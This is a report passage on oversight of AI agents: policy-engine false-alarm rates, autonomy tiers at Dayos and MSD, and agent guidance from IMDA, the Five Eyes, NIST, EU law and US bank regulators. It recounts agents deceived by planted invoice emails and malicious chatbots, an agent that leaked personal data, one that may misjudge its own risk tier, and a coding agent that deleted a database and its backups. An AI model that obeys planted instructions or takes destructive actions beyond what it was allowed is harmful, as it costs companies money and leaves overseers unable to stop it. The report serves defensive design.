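A false-alarm rate that looks low can still create a lot of work. Suppose a company's agents complete 2,000 runs a day, two of which are harmful. An engine that catches both and wrongly blocks 5% of the others stops about 100 harmless runs, so 98% of its alarms are false. A 2.3% rate would still produce about 46 false alarms a day. If a person has to review each alarm, the company again has reviewers who see mostly harmless requests and learn to approve them without checking carefully.

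The rate depends heavily on how specific the rules are. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) applies rules about sequences of actions to recorded runs, including AgentDojo's, so researchers can compare different rules on the same behaviour. Zheng and colleagues cite a replay of this kind in which generic rules caught 70.1% of successful AgentDojo attacks but also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs. That false-alarm rate is too high for a control that blocks actions, but it might be tolerable for one that only selects runs for later review.

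*Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (2026) reports that a system in which a model reviewed the agent's plans raised only four false alarms in 250 harmless runs, or 1.6%. All four came from plans with cautious wording such as "verify user permission before proceeding". A reviewer that reacts to such phrases may penalise the most careful agents.

The checks add little delay for an agent whose model may need several seconds to choose its next step. With 32 agents working at once, FORGE typically returned a decision in less than a millisecond. The method that allows for unknown correlations took an average of 221 milliseconds on one set of agent tasks and 303 on another, although Solko-Breslin and colleagues left out the most complicated tasks.

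Most of the lost time comes from what the agent does after a refusal. The medicine-research agents took an average of 67.3 seconds with FORGE, compared with 59.4 without it, because they had to request approval and try again. Zheng and colleagues found that agents repeated an unsafe request in 48.2% of cases when the refusal told them only that the record had changed, compared with 1.6% when it told them which condition had failed and the current value. Attestations take as long as the slowest source, and a phone call to Marlow could take until the afternoon.

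### Writing a rule for each request

Most of these systems enforce rules that someone wrote before the agent received its task. *Sapien* (2026) instead writes a new rule for each request. For the instruction "refund the person who sent me money last week", a list of permitted tools would have to include sending money, and would then allow any amount to anyone. Sapien's rule requires the agent to look up last week's transactions first, and then allows a payment only to a person and for an amount listed there. The system writes the rule before the agent reads any outside material, so an instruction planted in that material can't influence the rule.

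Palumbo and colleagues use only rules fixed in advance, because a program that turns a request into a rule may get the rule wrong. A company could reduce that risk by having the program fill in a template that a person has already approved. For "clear the overdue invoices", the template might allow payments only for invoices on the overdue list, in the amounts shown, to the accounts on file when the run began. That rule would have stopped the £8,400 from reaching the new account even if the agent had already edited the supplier file. But it would still have allowed full payment for the half-damaged delivery.

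## Autonomy levels and official guidance

A company can sort an agent's work by how much harm a mistake would cause, then let the agent do some of it alone, require approval for some, and keep the agent away from the rest. It doesn't need a policy engine or signed evidence for every small job. Several government bodies now recommend controls that increase with risk, though they disagree about how far to trust agents with serious work.

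### Three tiers of IT tickets at Dayos

Dayos, a Singapore company, sells Hero, an agent platform that automates work in business systems such as Oracle and SAP. In a case study published by IMDA, Dayos replaced its own IT ticketing system with an agent built on Hero. Before the agent went live, Dayos scored each type of ticket on three questions: how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo the action, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The scores put each type into one of three tiers:

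| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status inquiries | Proposes a solution, adjusts it until the user is satisfied, and closes the ticket without an engineer |
| 2 | 30% | Updates to the chart of accounts, failed connections between systems | Diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, which a qualified engineer must approve |
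| 3 | 10% | Production deployments, security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing |

A reviewer audits a cross-section of Tier 1 tickets biweekly, using the agent's record of how it classified each one and how confident it was. Dayos accepts the delay before review because it considers every Tier 1 action reversible.

That is doubtful for password resets and access requests. Attackers have long impersonated employees to get help desks to reset passwords. The company can change the password again, but the attacker may already have read the employee's emails. Asking the user to confirm the reset doesn't help, because the attacker is the one confirming it. A reset is low-risk only if something other than the agent has already verified who is asking.

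The agent also judges each ticket's urgency and complexity, so it may decide in practice which tier's rules apply. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise against this and say that designers or operators should determine when an action needs human approval. Suppose Dayos receives 1,000 tickets a month, 100 of which belong in Tier 3, and the agent mistakes 2% of those for Tier 1. It would then handle two dangerous tickets a month without an engineer. An auditor who read a tenth of the Tier 1 tickets would have only a 19% chance of seeing either one. Removing the agent's permission to make Tier 3 changes would be safer, because any such change it attempted on a misclassified ticket would fail.

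Dayos retired the old system in 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licence fees. The case study gives no figures for wrong answers, misclassified tickets or actions that someone had to reverse. Dayos also sells the platform, so the savings are better evidence of low cost than of safety.

### Five levels of agency at MSD

MSD, a pharmaceutical company with 75,000 employees, rates its AI agents on five levels of agency, which take into account what an agent can do, which data it can use and how closely people oversee it. According to IMDA's case study, agents at the lower levels get a quick review, and those at the middle levels go through MSD's established AI impact assessment. Agents at higher levels need a review by the people responsible for the company's overall system design, with testing where appropriate.

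MSD considers monitoring insufficient for the highest autonomy levels. It is building a layer that enforces policy while agents run, at the gateway through which they reach AI models. It won't enable those levels until the layer is ready. This order is sensible because a monitor can flag a payment but may not stop it in time.

Rating a whole agent is simpler than rating each of its actions, but one rating may not suit everything the agent does. The invoice agent mostly reads and compares documents, and only occasionally does something dangerous. A high rating would add unnecessary review to its routine work, while a low one would leave the bank details unprotected. A company could use both methods, using the agent's rating to decide how much testing it needs before release and the type of action to decide who must approve that action.

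By default, MSD also limits agents supplied with outside software to that software. An agent supplied with a sales system, for example, can't act in the payroll system. This makes sense because suppliers test their agents mainly within their own products. But it would not have prevented the loss-making sales in Acciarri and Sullivan's example, where four agents each stayed within one system and their combined actions caused the harm.

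### Reversible steps that end in an irreversible payment

Dayos's questions give a misleading answer if the company with the invoice agent applies them to one step at a time:

| Step | Harm from this step alone | Can the company undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Open the invoice and read the email | None | There is nothing to undo |
| Replace Marlow's bank details | None until someone pays | Yes, by restoring the old number |
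| Match the documents | None until someone pays | Yes, by matching them again |
| Schedule the payment | None until the evening | Yes, until the money leaves |
| The bank sends £8,400 | Up to £8,400 | Only if a bank can recover the money |

The agent performs only the first four steps, which all look harmless and reversible. The payment system carries out the fifth that evening, so a scheme that rates only the agent's own actions might not cover it.

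A better rule is to rate a change to a record by the most serious action that relies on it. If $s_0$ is the severity of the change alone, and $s_1, \dots, s_n$ are the severities of the actions that could use the changed record before an independent check, the rating is

$$R = \max(s_0, s_1, \dots, s_n)$$

On a scale from 1 to 5, the edit to Marlow's bank details might score 1 on its own, but it is rated 5 because it could lead to a payment to the wrong account, which scores 5. If the supplier system blocks the use of a new account until a clerk has phoned the supplier, no payment can rely on the unchecked edit, and the rating falls to 1.

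Any check that relies on undoing an agent's action also has to happen while someone can still undo it. If an agent schedules a mistaken payment at 10 a.m. and the money leaves at 6 p.m., the company has eight hours to cancel it. A fortnightly audit would find the mistake too late.

Human oversight is feasible if the company applies it to the right step. Suppose the agent handles 2,000 payments a month and 20 suppliers change their bank details. Confirming each change by phone takes ten minutes, or 200 minutes a month in total. The agent could do the rest alone under the manager's morning credential, which covers only listed invoices and accounts already on file. The autonomy tiers would then depend on the consequences of each task, and people would check only the few changes that could misdirect money.

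### Singapore's framework

IMDA published version 1.5 of its framework on 20 May 2026 and updated it on 5 June, after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework is voluntary and has four parts: assessing and limiting risks before deployment, making people meaningfully accountable, applying technical controls, and helping users act responsibly.

Under the first part, companies should assess separately how bad a failure could be and how likely it is. Severity depends on how much error the business can tolerate, what data and outside systems the agent can reach, whether it can change them or only read them, and whether anyone can reverse its actions. Likelihood rises with the agent's autonomy, the complexity of the task and the system, exposure to untrusted material, and reliance on an outside supplier that the company can't fully observe. Some tasks may suit a deterministic workflow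 better than an agent. After adding controls, the company still has to decide whether it can accept the remaining risk.

IMDA describes two options between approving every action and auditing the agent afterwards. A person can approve significant steps, or only critical steps and failures. IMDA prefers controls built into the system over instructions in a prompt.

IMDA's guidance leaves room for different policies on payments. It lists payments among irreversible actions that may need human approval, but elsewhere gives the example of requiring approval only for payments above a set amount. A small payment is no easier to recover than a large one. If the limit were £500, a fraudster could send 20 invoices for £450 each and receive £9,000 without anyone's approval, so a company also needs a limit on the total.

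In a separate case study, IMDA applied the framework to OpenClaw, the agent program that Shapira and colleagues studied. It advised organisations not to use the program as supplied for financial transactions or other critical work, and to prefer several narrow agents to a single powerful one. It also recommended attempting forbidden actions before deployment to check that the controls block them.

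Two of the framework's other cases describe tests of this kind. Knovel Engineering, an AI consultancy, tested whether an agent at the property company City Developments revealed information to staff who weren't authorised to see it. The testers used seven accounts with different access rights across four business areas and asked increasingly indirect questions, for example using a property employee's account to ask about a hotel's revenue. They compared the answers with those that authorised users received.

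In the other case, Google and Singapore government agencies tested agents that operate a computer screen. One agent included unnecessary personal details in applications for social assistance in "a significant number of cases", sometimes because it treated everything it had been given as required. In a separate test, malicious chatbots sometimes got an agent to visit arbitrary web addresses. IMDA's summary gives no failure rates for either test.

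In *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI) calls the framework a living document and says that IMDA is also preparing guidelines for testing agents.

### The Five Eyes guidance

The cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing alliance of five countries, jointly wrote the Australian guidance on agents. They released it on 1 May 2026, according to CISA (2026), one of the two US agencies involved. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners group the risks into five kinds: excessive privileges, poor design and configuration, unexpected behaviour, the connections between components, and unclear accountability.

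Their procurement example shows how several of these combine. A company lets an agent manage purchase approvals and correspondence with suppliers. To save trouble, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once. Other agents gradually come to rely on its output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool the agent uses and changes contracts and approves payments through the agent. The logs look normal because a trusted agent performed every action.

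The agent is a confused deputy, but the example also shows a weakness in rating components separately. The tool was low-risk by itself but became dangerous because the agent trusted it and had access to money. A company should rate a tool by what an attacker could reach through it, just as it should rate an edit to the supplier file by the payments that depend on it.

In the agencies' example of an accountability risk, one agent plans a task, another finds information and a third makes a payment, but the result is wrong. Investigators then face the scattered decisions and logs that Solozobov describes. Agents may also create other agents that operators can't see, and agents' logs may be so long and repetitive that useful entries are hard to find. The agencies recommend one audit log for all exchanges between agents and a written policy on who owns the risk and who is legally accountable.

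Their advice on approvals is less convincing. They suggest that several agents approve moderately risky actions, and that a person also approve high-stakes ones. Because models often make the same mistakes, approval by agents alone is a weak check unless they have different information or a fixed rule to apply.

The agencies restrict agents to low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, but they also recommend human approval for high-impact actions, temporary credentials for privileged ones, and greater autonomy as an agent proves reliable. This advice would be largely unnecessary if agents only ever did low-risk work, so the restriction is probably a starting point. The agencies tell organisations to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until security practices and standards mature, which implies that they could later relax the limit.

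Advice from July 2026 supports that reading. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended live monitoring, logs and a way to halt agents used for cyber defence, which is not a low-risk task. GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* reports that the directorate also advised increasing autonomy only as confidence and assurance mature.

### NIST's work on agent identity and controls

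In the United States, NIST has approached agents mainly by adapting existing security standards. In August 2025 it proposed overlays for its catalogue of security controls, which includes the change-control steps in CM-3. An overlay selects and adjusts controls for a particular kind of system, and NIST proposed separate ones for single agents and groups of agents. A company that already uses the catalogue could then adapt it for agents without starting again.

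In February 2026, NIST's cyber security centre published a concept paper on agent identity and authorisation. The centre asked how organisations should identify agents, prove whose authority an agent is using, limit agents' access and log their actions. It also suggested a practical project to test existing standards such as OAuth. The paper was a proposal for public comment and imposed no duties on private companies.

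### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act is binding, but it has no separate category for agents. Whether its strictest duties apply depends mainly on what a system is for. An agent that ranks job applicants or assesses people's creditworthiness would normally count as high-risk. Paying companies' invoices is not on the list of high-risk uses, even if an agent doing it can lose a lot of money.

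The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. Suppliers and the organisations using the systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. The Act doesn't require logs to record every step an agent takes, so a log could comply and still omit who authorised a particular step.

The Act also requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. A stop button is not enough for a fast agent, because the agent can finish before anyone presses it, as the coding agent that deleted a database and its backups in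 about nine seconds probably would have.

Under one provision, a company that takes a general-purpose office agent and changes its intended purpose to ranking job applicants can become the legal provider of a high-risk system and take on a supplier's duties. A manager could cause this by giving the agent new instructions, which is another reason to require review when an agent's purpose changes.

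Two recruitment agents in IMDA's framework show how people can stay involved. X0PA, which makes recruitment software, keeps human checkpoints at shortlisting and final selection, and trains users to recognise cases that the agent may misjudge, such as unusual careers. Workday tells users what its agent may not decide and explains each recommendation. These measures resemble what the Act requires, but the case studies don't test whether recruiters notice bad recommendations.

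The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, and some papers still give that date. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

Data-protection law already applies whenever an agent handles personal data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation generally gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions, such as explicit consent, come with safeguards. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The rule may therefore still apply when a person merely accepts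 an agent's recommendation. The United Kingdom relaxed its version in 2025 but kept the right to challenge significant automated decisions and obtain human intervention.

The UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), stressed in an exploratory report on agents in January 2026 that organisations remain responsible for the personal data their agents process. It also warned against defining an agent's purposes too broadly. An instruction to "help with finance" could make almost any use of a supplier's records seem relevant, but a reviewer can check whether a particular use was needed to "match these invoices".

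The French regulator, CNIL, has concentrated on how developers build AI systems, including their use of personal data for training. In 2024 it also published guidance for organisations that deploy generative AI, advising them to start from a specific need, list permitted and forbidden uses, and train their staff. This guidance predates the wide use of agents, but the list of uses it recommends is close to what a tiering scheme requires.

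### Why US bank regulators left agents out

Since 2011, American banks have followed official guidance on managing model risk, the harm that can come from relying on a faulty statistical model, such as one that predicts loan defaults. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced that guidance. The new version excludes generative and agentic AI because these are "novel and rapidly evolving", according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

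Agents also fit poorly within the guidance's definition of a model, which covers complex methods that turn data into quantitative estimates. A bank can compare those estimates with what later happened. If a model predicts that 3% of borrowers will default, the bank can count the defaults. The invoice agent produces an action instead, and whether that action was right may depend on a phone call. The scheduled payment job also falls outside the guidance, because the definition excludes deterministic, rule-based software.

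The exclusion doesn't exempt banks from managing agents. *SR 26-2 lands*, a blog post by the software vendor Roval AI, quotes a footnote saying that a bank's own risk management should guide its controls for tools the guidance doesn't cover. Laws on money laundering, lending discrimination and customer data still apply when an agent does the work.

Even for the models it covers, the guidance sets no enforceable standards. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* explains that supervisors won't criticise a bank just for departing from the guidance, but may do so if weak risk management contributes to unsafe practices or violations of law. A bank planning to use agents therefore knows that it must control them, but does not know what would satisfy an examiner. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that bankers must largely work this out themselves.

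The regulators promised to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including agents. By June, examiners had begun to ask about AI in routine examinations (PYMNTS, 2026, *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI*). In September, the umbrella group for state regulators, whose members supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). Later that month, state attorneys general urged Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal exclusion (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*). In October, six sources said banking regulators were increasing their efforts to contain AI risks (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*).

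The OCC then gave its examiners a framework for assessing banks' use of AI, announced on 4 November in OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the US government's new name for AI in general. The framework applies mainly to the generative and agentic systems left out in April (OCC, 2026). Its 16 components cover matters such as permitted uses, human control, testing, suppliers and recovery from failures.

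The framework suggests classifying risk by the consequences of a failure, how much agency the bank has given the system, and how closely people oversee it. Technical sophistication matters less. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. By that reasoning, the invoice agent would need stronger controls than a much more sophisticated research assistant.

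Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework sets no supervisory expectations for banks. The framework is still likely to influence them, because banks that know what examiners may ask have a reason to prepare answers.

### Low-risk tasks only, or more freedom by stages

These bodies agree on a good deal. IMDA, the Five Eyes agencies and the OCC all want controls to increase with the harm an agent could do. Most of them would extend existing rules rather than create a separate system for agents. The OCC, for instance, tells examiners not to treat AI as its own category of risk. The main differences appear when a company asks whether it may use the invoice agent:

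| Source | Binding? | What it would mean for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| IMDA | No | The company may use it if it limits the agent's access and has people approve significant steps |
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | No | Paying suppliers is probably too sensitive for now, though the agent could match documents |
| NIST's proposals | No | The agent needs its own identity, limited access and suitable security controls |
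| EU AI Act | Yes, but the high-risk duties start later | The duties on logging and human oversight would not normally apply |
| EU and UK data-protection law | Yes | The company must protect personal data in the emails and supplier records |
| OCC | No, and it concerns only banks | A bank could use it, but examiners may ask about the controls on payments |

The strictest advice is voluntary, and the AI Act's binding duties on high-risk AI would not cover a system that can send a company's money to a fraudster. This fits the Act's main purpose of protecting people's health, safety and rights, since a company that misdirects its own payment bears most of the loss. But the company can't use legal compliance as evidence that the agent is safe to run.

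Choosing between low-risk tasks and staged adoption partly means choosing which mistakes to tolerate. Restricting agents to document matching prevents the £8,400 loss but gives up most of the saving. Allowing payments in stages keeps more of the saving, provided someone checks the results before each new stage. The stricter advice seems right for bank details, because a phone call takes little time and the money may be unrecoverable. Staged adoption is reasonable for payments to accounts already confirmed if the company measures errors at each stage.

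### Missing measurements

None of these official documents reports whether organisations that follow it have fewer incidents. IMDA's cases come closest, but their figures mostly concern time and money. For example, Cyber Sierra's questionnaire agent reduced more than 100 hours of work to 15 minutes. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that methods for evaluating agents' security are immature and may give different results after small changes in wording.

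Companies with tiers are well placed to collect better evidence. Dayos could have engineers independently classify a random sample of tickets, then report how often the agent chose a lower tier than they did. It could also count how many Tier 1 actions someone later reversed, and how many of those caused harm first. To learn whether the tiers help, a company could give the same test tickets, some of them fraudulent, to two copies of the agent in a simulated system, with one working under the tiers and the other needing an engineer's approval for every action. If the tiered copy caused no more harm and took less of the engineers' time, the company would have a reason to extend the agent's autonomy.
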